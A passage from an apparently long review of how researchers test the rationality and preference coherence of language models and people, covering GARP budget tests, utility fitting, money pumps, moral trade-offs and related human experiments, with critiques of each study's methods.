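Training can set a model's risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus not used in training. They also penalized the model for responding to position or to an inferior third option, which raised its reflexivity score to about 0.99 in both cases. With the higher β, IIA was 0.80, below the untrained model's 0.92, and 5 of 120 chains formed cycles.

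### What a single letter leaves out

A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens, each chosen partly at random. That reasoning may already have reached A as the answer, in which case the scores for the two letters mostly reflect that conclusion. The random utility formula still describes the choice of the final letter, but it leaves out the randomness in the reasoning. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe what they measure as a model's default preference before it reasons.

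They also told four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. This made the position effect larger, even relative to the models' stronger preferences. In units of expected return, it grew from about 4.5 to 14 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B it grew from 1.0 to 1.9 and switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

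Models trained to reason at length may behave differently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without such reasoning on the four axioms that together imply expected utility. The models included two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo3-7B.

| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The answer depends on the order, or the model won't compare the options |
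| Transitivity | Three options compared in pairs, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life and a silence that costs a life | The answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | A certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of either amount with $10 otherwise | The preference reverses |

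The models that reasoned complied with the axioms more often than those that did not, in every family and at every size tested. Tak and colleagues write that the models that did not reason "often fail to satisfy even basic rationality requirements". This seems to conflict with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in models answering immediately, but the two studies treat the order of the options differently. Buchanan and Foster average over it, while Tak and colleagues count an answer that changes with the order as a violation of completeness. Tak and colleagues also include moral dilemmas, where a model may have no simple quantity to compare.

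The gain from reasoning may partly reflect better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model can then satisfy the axioms by calculating each option's expected value, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. Reasoning models also tended to calculate expected values in tasks that set no goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble had the higher expected value. Without reasoning, models often barely responded to expected value. *LLM Rationality*, which uses a different measure and includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, also found that longer reasoning helps, with diminishing returns.

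A model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about whether an AI could prefer either amount and concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", but then answered with the letter for $30.

Tak and colleagues also offered models a bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. This choice alone is compatible with expected utility, because a model may assign a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. It would be inconsistent only if the model also chose the known urn when betting on black. The ordinary version of Olmo3-7B largely chose according to the order in which the urns were presented, which made it look indifferent between them.

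### Questions with a right answer

In an earlier benchmark, *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tried to list everything that rational choice requires. They identified 64 elements, from basic arithmetic and transitivity to ignoring sunk costs and finding the best response to an opponent. They generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of these elements and graded the questions by difficulty from 1 to 13.

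Of the 14 models tested, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best: it was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, but no better than guessing from grade 9, where the questions about best responses began. These results describe models from 2023 and earlier.

Unlike a choice in a revealed-preference test, each STEER question has one correct answer, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can recognize good decisions. A model could explain the sunk-cost fallacy correctly and still commit it when managing a project, or answer a question about transitivity correctly and still have preferences that form a cycle.

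### Prices, bets and money pumps

A model's choices can also be inconsistent with the prices it states. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, three prompt formats, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of a modest prize but put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize.

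Suppose a model chooses a safer gamble over a riskier one, but prices the safer one at $240 and the riskier one at $280, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader could sell it the riskier gamble for $280, swap that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $240. The trader makes $40 and can start again. A test in which the model only chose between gambles would not reveal this inconsistency.

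Tak and colleagues found a simpler way for a trader to exploit models. They asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an object, such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for it. The models' selling prices were lower than their buying prices. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a trader could buy the mug from the model, sell it back, and make $2 each time. People usually ask more than they would pay, which can prevent a trade but does not make them exploitable.

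Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper tested exploitability more directly in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025). Andrews reports that they built money pumps and also used models' incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model might put the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. At those odds, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

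Chadwick and colleagues reduced these vulnerabilities by post-processing the models' outputs. This can make the combined system of model and software harder to exploit without changing the model, but it requires a rule for choosing which answers to change. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, so consistency alone doesn't determine which one to reverse.

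### What menus and budgets each detect

Researchers can easily change features of a menu that should not affect the choice. For instance, swapping two options exposes a model that always picks the first, which can still pass a budget test. Menus can also be used to directly test the independence axiom, which GARP does not require.

Budget tests use all the information in the choices they collect. Andrews points out that if choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show that they conflict with utility maximization. Separate axiom checks lack this guarantee. A model might prefer W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, but an experimenter who never asks it to choose between W and Y or between X and Z cannot find the cycle by checking sets of three. Each budget choice is also more informative than a choice from a pair, which rules out only one alternative. The CCEI also takes the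 size of errors into account, while the share of failed menus does not.

Choices from budgets can also test expected utility. Andrews recommends a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Portfolio choices satisfy it if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money can explain them all. Suppose a claim that pays if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays if it stays dry, and an agent buys 3 rain claims and 2 dry claims. Later, with a larger budget, it buys 20 rain claims and 30 dry claims when the dry claim costs twice as much. These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent could not have afforded the second purchase on the first occasion. But under expected utility with a concave utility function, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if rain is at most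 half as likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to a language model.

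## Language models trading off moral and social values

A budget test can use lives or principles instead of juice and money, as long as having more of one means having less of another. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind on people, which provides a human comparison for the studies of language models.

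### People deciding how to end a war

In an online survey, 1,745 American adults read about a war that country A was certain to win. If A bombed the civilians of country B, B would surrender sooner and fewer soldiers would die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die if A killed no civilians. Killing 1, 2 or 3 million civilians would reduce the soldiers' deaths to 4 million, 2 million or none, respectively. Participants picked the outcome that felt morally right to them.

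The two goods are civilians spared and soldiers saved, and in this scenario sparing one civilian means that two more soldiers die. Across the 21 scenarios, that number ranged from 1.17 to 7. Each participant went through the scenarios twice. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

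Participants could violate GARP up to 152 times in each set of 21 choices, and the median random chooser violated it 61 times. Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version, had no violations, and 94% had seven or fewer.

Some participants passed by following a simple rule, such as always sparing every civilian, and 367 people gave the same extreme answer all 42 times. Guzmán and colleagues therefore also looked separately at people who had chosen a compromise at least once, and 58% to 64% of them had no violations. For comparison, when the researchers randomly changed one answer from each perfectly consistent participant, only 39% still had no violations in the basic version.

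The participants' moral weights changed with the story. The researchers fitted a utility function from the same family as the one for the worms, which gave civilians a weight of 0.61 in the basic version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Most people therefore changed their judgments between versions but stayed consistent within each.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that an unconscious mental system weighs the two values and picks the outcome that is most right. They argue that conscious reasoning could not produce these results, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But a participant could satisfy GARP without tracking those comparisons. Rounding aside, anyone who saves a steadily larger share of the soldiers as each civilian death saves more of them will satisfy it, for the same reason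 that worms with a steadily rising feeding curve do. The participants' average answers followed this pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that people's moral judgments can be consistent, but weaker evidence about how people reach them.

### Giving survey answers a price

In October 2024, Seror asked 39 language models how far they agreed with five moral statements, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements concerned whether it is acceptable to:

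1. withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm;
2. let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
3. use personal data without consent for the benefit of society;
4. risk harm to a few people to save many;
5. restrict individual autonomy for the general welfare.

An ordinary survey involves no trade-offs, because agreeing with one statement leaves a respondent free to agree with the others. Seror created trade-offs by giving each model a budget of 12 points. Suppose agreement with the first statement costs 2 points per step and agreement with each of the others costs 1. The model's answers q₁ to q₅ must then satisfy

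2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

The answers (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) fit this budget. To raise its first answer by one step, the model would have to lower its other answers by two steps in total.

Unlike a shopper who always wants more juice, a model may not want to agree more strongly, so Seror varied the starting point from which the model paid to change its answers. If the starting point is (5, 0, 5, 5, 5), the model pays for each step by which it raises its second answer or lowers any of the others. Each of the five answers starts at 0 or 5, which gives 32 starting points, and five sets of prices for each make 160 rounds. Before these rounds, the model answered once without a budget. If it could have afforded those unrestricted answers in a later round, Seror switched to the opposite starting point, from which they cost at least 18 points, so the model could never afford them.

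In each round, a model received a list of 100 sets of answers that fitted the budget and replied with the number of one set. But 521 sets of whole-number answers fit each budget, so about four times out of five the list would not include the model's favourite. Even a model with perfectly stable preferences could therefore violate GARP, so Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists.

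### Seven models out of 39

Seven models beat random choice at the 5% level, and nine at the 10% level. The CCEIs were very low, between 0.167 and 0.417, while a typical random chooser scored about 0.3. Even at 0.417, a choice reveals a preference only over answers that would have used less than about 5 of the 12 points. Seror regards the scores as lower limits, because the short lists may have forced some of the violations. The scores can't be compared with the human results from the war dilemma, which had two goods and at most seven options per scenario.

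If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level and about four at the 10% level. If their results were also independent, the chance of seven or more passes at the 5% level would be about 0.3%, and the chance of nine or more at the 10% level would be about 1%. At least some of the models were therefore probably not choosing at random.

It is much harder to say which models pass. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best result, which only 0.6% of random choosers matched, while another version had one of the worst, which 97% matched. To limit false alarms when testing 39 models, researchers would normally require a figure much smaller than 5% from each, starting at about 0.13% for the best one. No individual model passes by that standard.

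In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, 32 of the 39 models failed the rationality test at the 5% level. The title suggests a stronger result, and the abstract omits that figure, emphasizing instead that at least one model from each major provider behaved as if guided by an underlying utility function. A provider with more models in the study is more likely to meet that standard by chance. Mistral had eight models, one of which passed narrowly, at 4.9%. If all eight had chosen at random, the chance that at least one would pass would still have been about 34%.

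Seror is more cautious in the body of the paper, warning that consistent answers may only imitate the moral language in a model's training text. Some models did not present their answers as preferences. One Mistral model described its answer as "just a random selection", and several models chose option 1 in every round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were listed in random order.

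Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers, which were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. Random picks would give similar estimates, because the answers on the lists average near the middle. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every question in the unrestricted round, yet its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have been censoring itself in that round, but mostly random choices in the other 160 rounds would explain the difference equally well.

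Llama 3.2 1B passed the test, while Llama 3.1 405B, with about 400 times as many parameters, did no better than chance. These results don't show that larger models have more consistent moral preferences, but a test this noisy could easily miss such a trend.

### Ranking hundreds of states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that consistency does grow with model size. They compiled about 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They showed each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

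Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. The researchers began with a random selection and then concentrated on events that they had compared less often or whose estimated utilities were close together. They used the answers to fit a Thurstonian model, a relative of the random utility model in which the utility of each event x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

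P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that they used as a measure of scale. Higher-scoring models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their choices. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choice.

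In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to its expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they still often named another.

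### How many lives for one life?

Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to estimate how models trade lives against each other, with results they describe as morally concerning. GPT-4o, for instance, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. To get such figures, they described events involving different numbers N of people and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

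for each country. If two countries have the same a, then N lives in the first are worth one life in the second when

N = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

A ratio of ten therefore requires a difference in b of only 2.3 times a. If a model's utility barely rises with the number of lives, a is small, and a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve, so GPT-4o might not choose one Japanese life over nine American ones if offered that choice. The researchers note that, when asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

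An agent can have exchange rates like these and still be fully coherent. Training can change a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, with a larger Llama model playing the citizens. The 8B model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on questions that were not used in training.

### How demanding was the test?

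Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on the wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little. These are good checks against the framing effects that lowered GPT-3.5's scores in the budget tests, but they cover only two closely related models.

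The order of the options still affected the answers. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference when forced to choose, because the utilities fit better after averaging over both orders. But averaging removes a pattern unrelated to the events, so it would improve the fit even if that pattern didn't reflect indifference.

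The low rate of cycles is less impressive because many of the comparisons were easy. Besides the kayak, the list of events included an asteroid causing global devastation and receiving $10. Any model that can tell good events from bad ones, and important events from trivial ones, will rank most sets of three such events without a cycle.

Better reading may also explain much of the improvement with scale. The paper's models ranged from Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B. A very small model may misread a description or lose track of which option is A, and so produce cycles even when its training has given it a clear tendency to favour some outcomes.

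### Making one outcome better in seven steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged the claim using finer comparisons. If an agent prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 100 events from *Utility Engineering*. For example, the versions of receiving a horse might range from a sick, untrained animal to a healthy champion.

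They compared each of the seven versions with the same 30 other events, asking each question ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's event over one of the other events as the ladder's event improved. A curve counts as ordered if this share never falls from one step to the next.

On average, 59.5% of curves were ordered across 16 configurations, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. Some configurations were the same model with and without reasoning. The table shows the six models tested both ways and the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

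| Model | Ordered, no reasoning | Ordered, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

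Reasoning raised the share of ordered curves in five of the six models, most of all in GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, and lowered it in GLM-4.5. Larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and two much smaller models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

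Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models are considerably less coherent than earlier work suggested, though they do not claim that the choices were random. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of each ladder's comparisons, and knowing the step helped predict the remaining choices for 95% of the ladders.

### A flat curve counts as ordered

A model can score highly on this measure without responding to the ladder or showing any preference between events. A model that always answers A picks the ladder's event whenever it comes first and never when it comes second, so its share is 50% at every step. Because the share never falls, every curve counts as ordered and the model scores 100%.

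A model with strong priorities can also produce flat curves. If it puts saving a child's life above owning any horse, it will choose the child at all seven steps. These choices are coherent, but they don't show whether the model can rank the horses consistently against other things.

Flat curves must have contributed to the highest scores. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves were ordered but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% were ordered without a detectable rise. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the improvements more often than Opus did, but less smoothly, with a significant upward trend in 86.1% of its curves and only 25.3% ordered.

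The effect of reasoning is therefore also harder to interpret. In all six models, fewer curves had a significant upward trend when reasoning was on. Reasoning may have removed some contradictions, but it may also have made the models more decisive, so that the same side won at every step, and either change would raise the share of ordered curves.

### When a dip is not a contradiction

The measure can also be too strict, because a single dip makes a whole curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a properly ordered curve with shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true probabilities and it gave 20 independent answers at each step, chance alone would produce at least one dip more than half the time.

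The answers were probably far from independent, however, because the temperature was 0. For models that answer immediately, asking ten times then adds little to asking once, so sampling noise is a poor explanation for their dips. The test for an upward trend also finds significant trends too easily, because it treats the 20 answers as separate pieces of evidence. Noise could matter more for models that reason first, since their reasoning may differ between attempts. The paper describes two ways of separating real reversals from noise but gives no results for either.

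Even a real dip need not contradict a fitted utility function. In the earlier example, event x had a mean utility of 1, y had a mean of 0, both had a variance of 0.5, and the model chose x 84% of the time. An improved version of x might have a mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, because the model's valuation of it is less certain. The model should then choose it over y with probability Φ(1.2/√2), or 80%. The share falls although the mean utility has risen, so a model could fit the utility function in *Utility Engineering* perfectly and still fail to produce an ordered curve.

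A dip is more serious when it crosses 50%, because the model's preferences can then form a cycle. For example, the model might usually prefer the better horse to the ordinary one, the ordinary horse to a kayak, and the kayak to the better horse. Counting these cycles would show how often dips lead to the kind of contradiction that Mazeika and colleagues looked for.

### Who decides which version is better?

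Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and also had the highest score of the models tested. It may have had an advantage in recognizing its own idea of a small improvement. People reviewed the ladders and revised 35, and GPT-5.5 then judged all 146 candidates. In one check, it looked for steps that changed something besides the intended feature. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders that passed the other two checks, which concerned the order of the steps.

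They also left out the events with the clearest order, such as receiving sums of money from $1 to $100 million, because these varied only in quantity. Of the 100 final ladders, 29 were about American politics and policy, where a stronger version of a policy is not obviously better.

The tested models mostly agreed with the order of the steps, which makes these choices less important. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two versions of the same event, they picked the supposedly better one 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with every comparison in 85 of the 100 ladders, yet only 58.6% of its curves were ordered, so disagreement about which version is better cannot explain most of its dips. This is the best evidence in the paper that models apply their preferences unevenly when they compare very different things.

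The differences between topics are less reliable. When models answered without reasoning, 68% of their curves were ordered for life and species, but only about 40% were for religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text about the more contested subjects. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkwardly worded steps could explain the gap.

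The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained to be an assistant. The researchers calculated its preferences from the probabilities of the two letters instead of from repeated answers. These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so flat curves could not raise its score. According to the paper's appendix, the model's preferences ran in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of its curves passed a test for an upward trend, so at least one of these results must be wrong. Without this version, the average score rises from 59.5% to 62.8%.

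### Does coherence grow with scale?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things over different ranges of ability. Mazeika and colleagues compared very weak models with the leading models of 2024 and tested whether they could rank a varied list of events without cycles. The more capable models clearly could. Ajayi and colleagues mostly compared more recent models, all with at least 3 billion parameters, and tested whether they responded smoothly to small improvements. Coherence may rise quickly until models can read the questions reliably, and then stop depending on size.

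The evidence that size makes no difference is weak because it comes mainly from three versions of GPT-5.4, which probably differ in training as well as size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, might make the smaller model more coherent. And because flat curves count as ordered, GPT-5.4 Mini may have scored higher than GPT-5.4 partly because it more often preferred the same side at every step. But Mazeika and colleagues' test had few hard comparisons, so the trend they found does not show that larger models have more coherent values in any demanding sense.

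Researchers could settle much of this by giving the ladders to the models from *Utility Engineering*, leaving out flat curves and counting only dips that cross 50%. They would also need families of models that differ in size but have the same training.

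## Whether violations come from random error, presentation or unstable preferences

Adults, children and language models have all violated GARP on some tests and come close to satisfying it on others. The table compares some of the main results. The mean for three assets comes from *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), which scored the same 154 people as Dembo and colleagues.

| Agents | Study | Budgets or menus | No violation | Mean CCEI | Random choice on the same test |
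|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a brain scanner | Kurtz-David and colleagues | 108 | 0% | 0.94 | Median CCEI 0.48 |
| Adults dividing money among three assets | Aguiar and Kashaev | 50 | 13% | 0.87 | – |
| American adults online, risky assets | Chen and colleagues (2023) | 25 | 61% | 0.98 | Mean CCEI about 0.72 |
| Chinese supermarket customers, in an experiment | Chen and colleagues (2025) | 22 | 28% | 0.94 | 1.5% score above 0.90 |
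| Undergraduates choosing snacks | Harbaugh and colleagues | 11 | 65% | 0.94 | Mean CCEI 0.65 |
| Second graders choosing snacks | Harbaugh and colleagues | 11 | 26% | 0.93 | Mean CCEI 0.65 |
| Fifth graders choosing pens or pencils | Caliari and colleagues | 11 | 47% | – | 0.1% pass |
| Adults judging a war dilemma | Guzmán and colleagues | 21 | 71–78% | – | Median of 61 violations |
| Nematode worms, group averages | Katzen and colleagues | 7 | 100% | 1 | 87% pass |
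| GPT-3.5, risky assets | Chen and colleagues (2023) | 25 | 95% | 0.998 | Mean CCEI about 0.72 |
| Language models rating moral statements | Seror | 160 | 0% | 0.17–0.42 | CCEI about 0.3 |

The table should not be read as a ranking, because the tests differ in length. The undergraduates and the adults in the scanner have the same mean CCEI, but 65% of the undergraduates had no violations and everyone in the scanner had at least one. The undergraduates' 11 budgets make 55 pairs of choices that could conflict, while the adults' 108 budgets make 5,778. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of conflicting, a person would have no violations 95% of the time on the shorter test and 0.3% of the time on the longer one. The CCEI also depends on length, because an extra choice can add conflicts but not remove them.

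Measuring each score by its distance from random choice would not solve the problem. Echenique showed that two tests can be equally hard for a random chooser to pass but differ greatly in how well they detect someone whose tastes change. The rows also describe different things: the choices of single people, averages over many worms, and repeated runs of one computer program.

A few comparisons across designs are still informative. Kurtz-David and colleagues compare their healthy participants with patients tested by Camille and co-authors, who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The healthy participants had an average CCEI of 0.94 on 108 budgets, while the patients averaged 0.90 on 11 budgets. Since the longer test is harder, its length cannot explain the healthy participants' higher average.

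### Random error in valuing the options

Someone may have a stable ranking of bundles but estimate their value a little differently each time. Kurtz-David and colleagues looked for signs of this in the brain activity of 33 people, who had up to 12 seconds for each choice. The CCEI gives one score per person, so the researchers built an index that scores each choice. For each person, they found the utility function that could fit all the choices with the smallest cuts to the budgets, then repeated the calculation leaving out each choice in turn. The more the cuts shrank without a choice, the more that choice had contributed to the inconsistency.

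Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two parts of the cingulate cortex was stronger for more inconsistent choices. It also rose with the estimated value of the chosen bundle. The researchers found no such link in the visual cortex.

The researchers use a random utility model to explain why a brain region that computes value should be more active when a person chooses badly. Suppose one bundle is worth 4 to someone and another is worth 2, and the brain adds random noise to both values. The person chooses the worse bundle only when its noise exceeds the other's by more than 2. If the noise is skewed, so that it is occasionally very large, the total signal will on average be stronger when the worse bundle is chosen.

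This evidence is consistent with random error but does not prove it. The link between inconsistency and brain activity depends on the index used, and it was not significant for two indices that assume no particular form of utility function. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variation in these indices, one of which was zero for 73% of choices. They also tested whether clumsy pointing or trouble with numbers could explain the violations, by asking participants to hit a marked point or a given pair of coordinates. Neither kind of imprecision was significantly correlated with inconsistency, but with 33 participants at most, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The noise in the model could come from neurons, but also from lapses of attention or switching between rules of thumb.

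A brain-stimulation experiment by Li, Ball and colleagues (2020), *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making*, comes closer to testing a cause. They passed a weak current through the scalp over a region that contributes to both attention and social behaviour. Participants divided money between themselves and a charity on 50 budgets. Each of the three groups had 34 people. One group received anodal current, which researchers generally use to make neurons more excitable, another received the opposite (cathodal) current, and the third received a sham treatment.

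| | Anodal current | Sham | Cathodal current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Mean number of GARP violations | 12.2 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Share given when giving was cheap | 46% | 35% | 38% |
| Share given when giving was expensive | 30% | 32% | 35% |

Even the sham group's choices were far from random. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports that simulated random choosers in a similar giving task average a CCEI of 0.60. Li and colleagues conclude that anodal current made the brain's valuations more precise. They used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the anodal and sham groups still differ significantly in CCEI (p = 0.015), but not in the number of violations (p = 0.07). The anodal group also responded more to the price of giving and tended more towards equal splits. The current may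 therefore have made people pay more attention to prices, or changed what they wanted, instead of reducing noise.

Forecasting provides indirect evidence that violations are often small departures from a stable pattern. Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2, an Amazon forecasting model, on artificial shoppers who all satisfied GARP, then used it to predict the later choices of the 154 people in the three-asset experiment, most of whom violated GARP. The retrained model's error was 31% lower than the original model's when predicting the next choice and 17–18% lower when predicting 5 to 15 choices ahead. However, much of the gain may come from learning that people buy less of a good when its price rises, which is also true of many agents that violate GARP.

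### Variation that people intend

People sometimes give different answers to the same question on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (working paper 2015, published 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times, with some repetitions far apart and others in a row. For the repetitions in a row, they told participants in advance that the question would repeat. A large majority changed their answers in both cases, and people who varied more in one case tended to vary more in the other.

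A gradual change in taste could explain different answers an hour apart, but hardly different answers to three identical questions in a row. Participants may instead have been hedging. If the experimenter pays out one of three answers at random, answering A, A and B gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Under expected utility, this mixture is worth

⅔U(A) + ⅓U(B),

which is never more than the value of the better option. Someone who mixes on purpose therefore either likes A and B equally or does not maximize expected utility.

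Indifference can explain cycles on menus, as it may have for some of the children choosing pens, but it cannot explain GARP violations on continuous budgets. If several bundles tie for best and the agent picks one of them at random, it has still maximized its utility, so its choices satisfy GARP. To violate GARP, it must sometimes pick a worse bundle, perhaps because it cannot tell slightly worse bundles from the best ones. It could also violate GARP by hedging across budgets, for example by putting everything in account X on one round and everything in account Y on another. Experimenters usually assume that people do not hedge this way, although they can, because only one round counts for payment.

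Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in people's choices is deliberate. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a later survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), reports that people who want to randomize in one kind of choice tend to want to in others. *Deliberately Stochastic* cites an experiment by Dwenger and co-authors in which many people chose a lottery between two allocations over either allocation. The same team found similar patterns in applications to German universities, where students submit several rankings. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the 2017 experiment while tracking participants' mouse movements, and also linked the variation to deliberate choice. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that ordinary noisy choice accounted for most mixing, while preferences that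 favour mixtures or leave some options unranked accounted for only a small share.

### Mistakes that people would correct

Whether a violation is a mistake depends partly on what the person thinks of it afterwards. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. For example, the transitivity rule would choose lottery A over C for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. The rules were six standard axioms and their opposites, so the opposite of transitivity would choose C over A for the same person. About 85% of participants wanted each axiom, and about 10% wanted each opposite.

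Participants then chose between lotteries in 33 questions, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had violated the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom they had selected. Participants could change their lottery choices, their selection of the axiom, both or neither.

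| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

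(Stochastic dominance requires choosing a lottery that is at least as likely as the other to pay more than any given amount. The remaining participants made other changes.)

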